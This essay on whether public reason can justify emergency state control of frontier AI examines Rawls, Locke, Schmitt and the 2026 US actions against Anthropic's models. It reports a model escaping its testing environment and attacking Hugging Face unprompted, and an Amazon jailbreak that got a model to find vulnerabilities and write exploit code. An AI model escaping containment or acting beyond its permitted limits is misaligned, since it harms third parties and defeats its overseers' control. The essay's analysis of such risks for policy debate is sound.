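# Can Public Reason Justify Emergency State Control of Frontier AI?

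## Emergency control of AI and the question of legitimacy

Emergency control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of exceptional state authority over the companies that build the most capable AI models, on the ground that a model poses a grave and urgent danger. A government may order a company to delay a model's release, withdraw a model already in use, or hand one over for government use. These orders are emergency measures, rather than ordinary regulation, when officials act faster or with fewer checks than the law normally allows. In June 2026 the United States government forced Anthropic, an AI company, to withdraw two models from public use, and members of Congress have since proposed writing such powers into law.

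These measures raise the old philosophical question of when a government has the moral right to coerce people who disagree with its reasons. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) developed an influential answer, public reason, which holds that a government must justify its basic uses of power by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. For Rawls, reasonable citizens offer others fair terms of cooperation and accept that free people will go on disagreeing about religion, philosophy and morality. Emergencies make this standard harder to meet because the evidence is often secret, experts dispute the forecasts, and officials say there is no time to argue.

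### Frontier AI and the dangers that governments cite

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many different tasks. One model can write computer code, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few companies do it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do Chinese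 companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The definition is relative, so the models it covers change every few months as better ones appear. This makes it awkward for a government to attach legal consequences to the term. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the US executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model can therefore be at the frontier in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the order, and the public cannot check where the threshold is.

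Governments cite three main dangers, of which misuse has the most evidence behind it. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned, in a summary of the June order, that AI can find unknown flaws in software, write working attacks and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November 2026 that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was not finished. Biological and chemical weapons are a related worry. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

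Loss of human control is the danger that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stopped at December 2025, judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to pose this danger. But by the end of November, Burnham was warning in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems build their own successors. He drew on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, which states that companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that how far it will go is "highly uncertain".

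The third danger is that a hostile state gains the lead. The June order refers to theft by adversaries and to American "global AI dominance", and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists keeping the United States ahead among the order's purposes. Misuse and loss of control, the other two dangers, are reasons to hold a model back, but this one is a reason to release it quickly, or at least to get it to the military quickly. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, accordingly describes the order in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as having two goals, faster innovation and better security.

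The dangers also differ in how much a citizen must take on trust to accept a restriction. A government can show citizens a hacked network, but it can only offer a forecast about machines that improve themselves, and the threat from a rival state depends on guesses about what its leaders would do with a lead. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in a useless or harmful measure and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

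### Forms of control, from mild to severe

The measures open to a government differ mainly in how much they take out of a company's hands. In rough order of coercion:

1. Duties to report. The company must tell the state certain things but stays free to build and sell. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state passed as *California SB 53* (2025), is an example. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must report a critical safety incident, such as model behavior that causes or seriously risks death, within 15 days, and in some cases within 24 hours.

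2. Early government access. Officials examine a model before others get it. Under the June order, developers can give the federal government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary on paper, and the text expressly denies that it creates any licensing requirement.

3. A suspension order. The government stops or restricts the development, release or use of a particular model. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would have to keep the technical means to comply. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced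 the bill with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, and by late November wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year's session, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

4. Compelled service. The company loses the right to refuse. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute of 1950, lets the president require American firms to accept contracts for national defense and put them ahead of other customers. An order of this kind to an AI company might oblige it to supply a model that it would rather not supply.

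5. Government takeover. The state runs the company or owns it. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railroads for the war effort, and the government ran them until 1920. For AI this remains a proposal. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported the president's remark that Washington might acquire shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would fall well short of running them. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the whole distance: Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that "oligarchs" cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction.

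The order is only approximate. A year-long suspension may hurt a company more than a single compelled sale, and suspending every model in the country would affect far more people than taking over one small firm. The official label for a measure is also a poor guide to how much choice it leaves. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after companies saw what happened to Anthropic in June, early access was voluntary in name only, because it is hard to refuse a request from an official who has just suspended a competitor's model.

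### Legality, acceptance and legitimacy

People who argue about such measures often mix up three questions: whether the law gives the official this power (legality), whether people believe the measure is justified and go along with it (acceptance), and whether the government has a moral right to take it (legitimacy).

An emergency order can be legal and widely accepted without being legitimate. Suppose a country's trade minister can by statute halt the sale of any product for 30 days if the minister considers it a danger to the public. A company is about to release a new AI model, and the minister halts the release, announcing that the model can break into hospital computers. The government's own testers have found no such ability, and the minister wants to give a friend's company time to catch up. The courts uphold the order because the statute leaves the judgment of danger to the minister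 alone, and polls find that four in five citizens, unaware of the test results and the motive, approve. Almost nobody who learned these facts would say that the minister had a right to halt the release.

In a different case, there is no such statute, and the testers really have found that the model can shut down hospital networks. The minister halts the release anyway, publishes the findings, lets the company answer them in parliament within the week, and lifts the order as soon as the hospitals have repaired their systems. A court later rules that the minister had no power to act, and customers who had been waiting for the model are furious. The order was illegal and unpopular, but there is a serious case that it was legitimate.

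The second half of the example is more contentious, because someone may object that an official who acts without legal authority cannot be acting legitimately, however good the reasons. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025), which compares five classic theories of political authority, traces a version of this objection to the English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704). Locke held that rulers must govern by known, standing laws and not by decrees made up for the occasion. He also held that lawmakers who violate natural rights forfeit their authority even if they follow the proper procedure. On this account, legality is a large part of legitimacy but not all of it, and the dispute over emergencies is largely about whether an official can ever act legitimately without legal authority.

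Acceptance is easy to confuse with legitimacy because social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean citizens' belief that a government is justified, which Chung and Schiff call subjective legitimacy. This belief matters in practice because people comply more readily with institutions they think are fair. It cannot settle the moral question, though, since a government can produce the belief by frightening people or by lying to them, as the minister did. Critics of real orders draw the same distinctions. The Center for American Progress objected that the Trump administration had taken control of AI releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress, but allowed in the same article that the administration's action against one Anthropic model "may have been legitimate".

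### Four ways to judge an emergency measure

Public reason requires officials who suspend an AI model to give citizens reasons that do not depend on a particular religion, ideology or vision of the technological future, and that people who disagree about those things could accept.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer applied the term "supreme emergency" to war. It means a danger so close and so terrible that a government may override moral limits that are normally absolute, such as the ban on killing civilians. Walzer set a very high bar for what counts as such a danger.

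Legal and political theorists of emergency powers disagree sharply about who may declare an emergency, who can check the declaration, and how the powers end. Some would leave the judgment to the executive because they think only the executive can move fast enough. Others would have a legislature authorize the powers in advance and put a time limit on them.

International relations scholars in Copenhagen, chiefly Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed securitization theory in the 1990s. In their account, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with standing presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this. Measures that would otherwise be out of bounds then become possible. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, and those who use it tend to ask who gained from the alarm and how the issue can return to ordinary politics.

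The same order can do well by some of these standards and badly by others. Suppose a government orders a suspension because a classified test appears to show that a model could disable a national power grid. If the result is right, someone who defends the order because the danger is large and imminent will care little that the test is secret. A follower of Rawls will see the secrecy as a serious problem, because citizens cannot weigh a reason they cannot see. A lawyer might be satisfied if the legislature had created the power and a judge with security clearance could review its use. A securitization scholar could accept all of that and still worry that the announcement had ended a public debate about AI that was only beginning. They would still disagree if they all had the same facts, because one fears catastrophe, another the use of power without public reasons, another unchecked officials,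 and another the end of public debate.

### Why leaving the companies alone also needs a defense

Private control of frontier AI also needs justification, including when it resumes after an emergency, because companies hold power too. Their executives decide when a model is safe enough to release and who may use it, and the consequences of their mistakes fall partly on people who never bought anything from them. For example, an attacker might use a model to break into the network of a hospital that never agreed to the company's safety policy.

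Governments can also be on the weaker side of this relationship. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the UK AI Security Institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Whatever the company's reasons, a private firm could decide whether a democratic state inspected a technology that the state regarded as a security risk. Burnham argues that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

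A deeper argument than the one from bargaining power is that leaving companies in control of their models is also a decision about how to use state power. Companies have this control because the state enforces property rights, contracts and trade secrets, and because legislators have so far chosen to require little of them. The people this decision puts at risk can ask for reasons, just as a company can when officials suspend its model.

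Libertarians resist this step. For the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002), a distribution of holdings is legitimate if it came about through just acquisition and voluntary exchange, and state protection does not make it more legitimate. On that view the company needs no further defense. Chung and Schiff reply that the theory fits AI badly because many of AI's harms reach people who took part in no exchange. Nozick recognized a similar difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he allowed that a community may forbid some activities that put others at risk if it compensates those the ban disadvantages. So even his theory does not clearly rule out a suspension with compensation.

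A more practical objection is that state control may be worse than private control. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs, and he opposes such control for AI. Unlike an AI company, the state can fine and imprison people, and citizens cannot change governments as easily as customers change chatbots. The Center for American Progress warns that, under secret rules, an administration could name its own party a "trusted partner" with early access to the newest models before an election, and leave the other party out.

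These are good reasons to demand more of the state than of a company, but the company must still give reasons. They are weakest for people outside the market, because competition between AI companies does little to protect them and may endanger them if it rushes a release. The comparison has to be between a specific state order, with its checks and time limit, and a specific company's discretion over a specific model.

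## How the United States controlled frontier models in 2026

The first American dispute of 2026 over control of a frontier model grew out of a military contract. The Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) bought Anthropic's Claude models and originally accepted terms that ruled out certain uses. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

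On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new language. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute on defense contracts, if Amodei did not. Anthropic refused on February 26.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Writing the day after the meeting, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands. Hegseth probably had in mind Title I of the Act, which gives the president two kinds of power.

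Under the first power, the president can make a company fill defense orders before its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. If it were applied to Anthropic, the Pentagon would get the same Claude as other customers, only sooner. Neither side disputed this power.

The second goes much further. The president can require a capable company to accept a contract it does not want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, and both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But little law defines how far the power reaches. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented how rarely presidents have used the allocation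 power since the Korean War.

Lawyers disagree mainly about whether the government can make a company supply something it does not already sell. Some federal agencies believe it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and the Commerce Department's regulations normally let a company turn down an order for an item it does not supply. So it matters a great deal whether "Claude without the restrictions" is a new product.

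If the Pentagon only wanted Anthropic to drop the restrictions from the contract, officials could argue that this would change the terms of sale but not the model. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers unrestricted Claude to nobody. Rozenshtein thought both sides had serious arguments, with the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoring the government.

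A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compared it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, but the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression, which courts have not settled.

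A company that defies a formal order risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and go straight to court. Rozenshtein added that Hegseth did not need to win in court, as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### The supply chain designation and the lawsuits

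After Anthropic refused, Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later court opinion. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it received notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the label was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, which is for products the military cannot do without.

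Hegseth used two statutes, a military procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to their use go to different courts (Mayer Brown 2026), so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the procurement designation on March 26. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that she found evidence the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The government appealed. In late August the California court again ruled against the Pentagon.

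The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to pause the other designation, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request still seemed to be pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit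 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### The executive order of June 2

The government next turned to the release of models to the public. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified benchmark for "covered frontier models". He cited no specific statute, only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws.

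The order gave officials at the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered. After the government had early access, the developer could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next, so that defenders of critical infrastructure had it early. The 30-day limit covers only the time before those partners receive the model, so the public might have to wait longer.

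The White House order disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks officials have misapplied the benchmark cannot sue under the order. It also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum on national security uses of AI. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

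### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable went to the public with safeguards that block many requests related to hacking. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real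 time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, with which officials privately notify one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the 2026 action the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

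Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows officials to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but they knew of no precedent for using the regulation to cover every foreign person in the world.

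A more basic doubt is whether letting someone use a model is an export at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce Department officials did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

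Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay questions whether this is enough. An engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

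### The reasons, the objection and the withdrawal

The government did not publish its reasons, so accounts of them come from officials who spoke to journalists and from Anthropic. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the problem.

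Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw had damaged the government's trust. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) recounts a fuller version that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave in October. He said Anthropic refused to pull back the model after the government learned of the jailbreak, and was under export controls within two hours.

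Anthropic disputed the size of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the flaws it had seen Fable find were minor and already known. Later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models, so others who have the Amazon report can repeat the comparison.

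Apart from the technical dispute, Anthropic objected to the process. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the directive met none of those conditions. It also warned that recalling models over jailbreaks this narrow, if applied generally, would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier company.

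Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, citing "significant progress", as Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30 he withdrew the controls entirely, after the bureau that handles export licenses reassessed the risk of diversion. Fable became available to the public again on July 1.

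In those two and a half weeks Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, fast notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply to models it has not yet built, even though the controls have ended.

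### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of the partial clearance for Mythos, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. The company described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. No official issued a public order, and OpenAI cited no legal duty to comply. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

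In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on companies choosing to share their models.

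On September 29, executives of major AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. Five days later, the president announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Michael became a vice chair, responsible for the government's dealings with the AI companies.

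In this role, he raised the prospect of further export controls. Asked in an October interview whether they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were, and pointed to past limits on encryption exports. He added that the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. In June, Lutnick had cited the danger that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. Michael described a much wider purpose for export controls, as a response to companies that do not cooperate.

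### Voluntary review or de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, in which a company needs official permission before it can sell. Conner, who wrote the center's analysis, contends that the administration now sets the standards a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step goes that far, but he bases his argument on the sequence of events. The government suspended Anthropic's models on June 12, and two weeks later OpenAI delayed a launch at officials' request. Conner reads that delay as the effect of an implicit threat. He wants Congress, where several bills are pending, to replace the arrangement with public rules.

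In July, the Congressional Research Service instead described the executive order as expanding voluntary oversight without imposing licensing or preclearance. Its analysts worried that the scheme would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. They wrote before the framework was finished and focused mainly on the order's text, but they did suggest that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' willingness to comply.

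Lawyers at Mayer Brown offer some support for a narrower reading of the directive. It could mean that officials now claim authority over AI models in general, or that they wanted to deal with the hacking abilities of two particular models. The first reading would make something like licensing possible for any model, while the second would make the directive closer to a product recall. According to OpenAI, the staged release of GPT-5.6 was a temporary measure while the government worked out its procedures.

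The two sides would disagree about what would happen to a company that declined the early review and released a covered model on its own schedule. The review is voluntary if officials would allow the release, but it is effectively a license if they would respond with an "is informed" letter. Neither of the documented cases shows which they would do, because OpenAI agreed to wait, and the refusal that Michael described concerned a model that Anthropic had already released.

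## The case for leaving emergencies to the executive

Anthropic wanted Congress to write the rules for blocking a model before officials used them, and the customer who sued over the June directive wanted a court to review it. Defenders of executive power argue that some dangers arrive faster than a legislature can meet or a judge can hear evidence, so someone must have the authority to act first.

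### Locke on acting without law

John Locke insisted on standing laws, but he also wrote the classic defense of departing from them. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he called this power prerogative, "the power of doing public good without a rule". An executive who uses it acts where the law gives no direction, and sometimes against the law. Locke defended it on the practical grounds that legislatures do not sit all the time, they have too many members to move quickly, and nobody can foresee every accident. Even a sensible law can do harm if officials apply it rigidly. For example, Locke thought officials may pull down an innocent person's house to stop a fire next door from spreading.

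Locke argues that officials may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. An AI company that has broken no law is in a similar position to the owner of that house. On Locke's view, officials may still stop its model if that is the only way to protect everyone else.

Locke, however, let the executive use this power only for the people's good, and only until the legislature could conveniently meet. A legislature that later restricts it by statute takes nothing that belonged to the ruler, because the ruler never had a right to use it for any other purpose. Locke also thought the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors cited them as precedent for claiming the same freedom of action. If a ruler abuses prerogative and no one on earth can judge the dispute, the people may "appeal to heaven", which in practice means they may resist.

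### Schmitt on the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) defended a much larger power. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", a sentence that Dotti treats as a summary of the whole book in *Some Remarks on Carl Schmitt's Notion of »Exception«*. An exception is a situation so far from normal that the ordinary rules no longer fit it. Schmitt reasoned, as Criddle (2010) summarizes in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, that nobody can anticipate the details of an emergency, so no rule written beforehand can govern it. The sovereign must therefore have full discretion to decide whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

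Schmitt attacked the liberal idea that citizens answer to general laws and never to the will of particular people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he thought no legal order could work without a sovereign authority. Schmitt left it to the ruler to judge whether he was right to act, whereas Locke thought that depended on the public good.

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and the next year defended Hitler's killing of his political opponents. That record does not refute the argument, but the argument's premise does not fully support its conclusion. Nobody can list every dangerous thing a future AI model might do, but a legislature can still decide beforehand which official may order a model stopped, how long the order lasts and who reviews it.

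### Posner and Vermeule on politics as the real check

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended a version of Schmitt's position using evidence about how governments behave. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule 2009) compares the American responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. They attribute to James Madison the view that the executive acts only after Congress has debated and authorized the action, or takes interim steps until Congress meets. They found that neither response followed this pattern. The public demanded quick action, nobody knew much, and legislators and judges were aware of their own ignorance. Posner and Vermeule argue that rational people in that position "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best".

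The record they describe fits this fairly well. Congress authorized military force a week after the 2001 attacks and passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, about five weeks later. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House rejected the plan, the stock market plunged, and Congress then passed a law that included the core of the request and some extra powers. Judges said almost nothing about counterterrorism until 2004. When the Supreme Court ruled against the administration in 2006 and 2008, it ordered nobody released.

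Posner and Vermeule think presidents are still restrained, but more by politics than by legal rules, because a president who wants to act needs people to believe him. President Bush's administration claimed an inherent power to defy statutes after 2001, but deferred to Congress in 2008. Posner and Vermeule attribute the change to the popularity and credibility Bush had lost over the Iraq war, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the handling of Hurricane Katrina, rather than to any difference in the law. According to Huq's *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012), they extend the claim beyond emergencies in *The Executive Unbound*, arguing that neither law nor Congress nor the courts meaningfully constrain the executive in practice.

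Critics doubt that law matters so little. A reviewer for Law & Liberty points out that presidents sought approval from Congress for each of the three major wars after the Cold War, and that polls showed large majorities wanted them to. This suggests that public opinion partly enforces the law. Another critic, in the Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound*, argues that vague standards in administrative law help judges more than presidents, because judges can choose how strictly to apply them. Epstein (2023) tested one of Vermeule's hypotheses about judicial deference quantitatively and rejected it. Vermeule himself concluded in 2008 that executives got less than they wanted from the American laws of 2001 and from Britain's Terrorism Act of 2006.

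The courts have split in the lawsuits over Anthropic. The San Francisco judge stopped the Pentagon within weeks, far faster than the courts moved after 2001, while the appeals court in Washington deferred to it. But a pattern of deference does not show that deference is wise. Defenders of deference must also show that the executive decides better than the alternatives, and frontier AI may be their strongest example.

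### The argument applied to frontier AI

In its strongest form the case runs as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly. Developers may discover only after training that a model can break into systems that earlier models could not touch.
2. Executive officials hold the relevant intelligence, such as classified test results and reports on foreign hackers.
3. AI companies cannot protect their models against a determined foreign state.
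4. Delay may be irreversible. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a hostile government has copied them.
5. When a danger is sudden and irreversible, and one institution has more information and speed than the others, that institution should decide and the others should judge it afterwards.
6. Therefore the executive should be able to suspend or take control of a frontier model without first asking a court or a legislature.

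There is good evidence that capabilities arrive suddenly. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* cites an unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that Anthropic conceded the central point when it kept Mythos from the general public. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release can hardly claim that releasing it is an ordinary business decision.

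The executive can also move quickly, as it did against Fable. But if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was minor, that episode shows that a fast decision can rest on a poor assessment.

The claim about intelligence is weaker than it looks. Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak, and the government did not need an intelligence agency to learn of it. Leicht regards independent evaluation organizations as the largest pool of expertise outside the AI companies. He also describes how the claim can be self-fulfilling, since once officials classify the important information, intelligence agencies can say that only they know enough to decide, and outsiders cannot check. Superior information does not guarantee action, either, and if only the executive has authority to act, no one else can step in when it does nothing. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reported that after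 industry leaders voiced concern about misuse in 2026, President Trump replied that the country already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies.

Foreign theft is a real danger. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party appears to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. His examples of Chinese intrusions include the theft of personnel records from a federal agency, the Office of Personnel Management. Companies may be unable to keep out a foreign state, but the government may be unable to as well.

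Irreversibility matters most when someone steals a model or a developer publishes its weights. It matters less when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it in an evening, as Anthropic did on June 12. A delay of a few days could still be disastrous if attackers used the model in the meantime, but for models that can be withdrawn, the argument supports a power to halt access briefly much better than it supports a takeover.

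### From a government project to soft nationalization

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the larger proposal in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 the US government would run a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might work with the government much as large contractors work with the Pentagon, without necessarily being bought. Aschenbrenner thought that start-ups could not keep their secrets from China or manage the most dangerous period of development, and that only a government had a chain of command fit for such a weapon.

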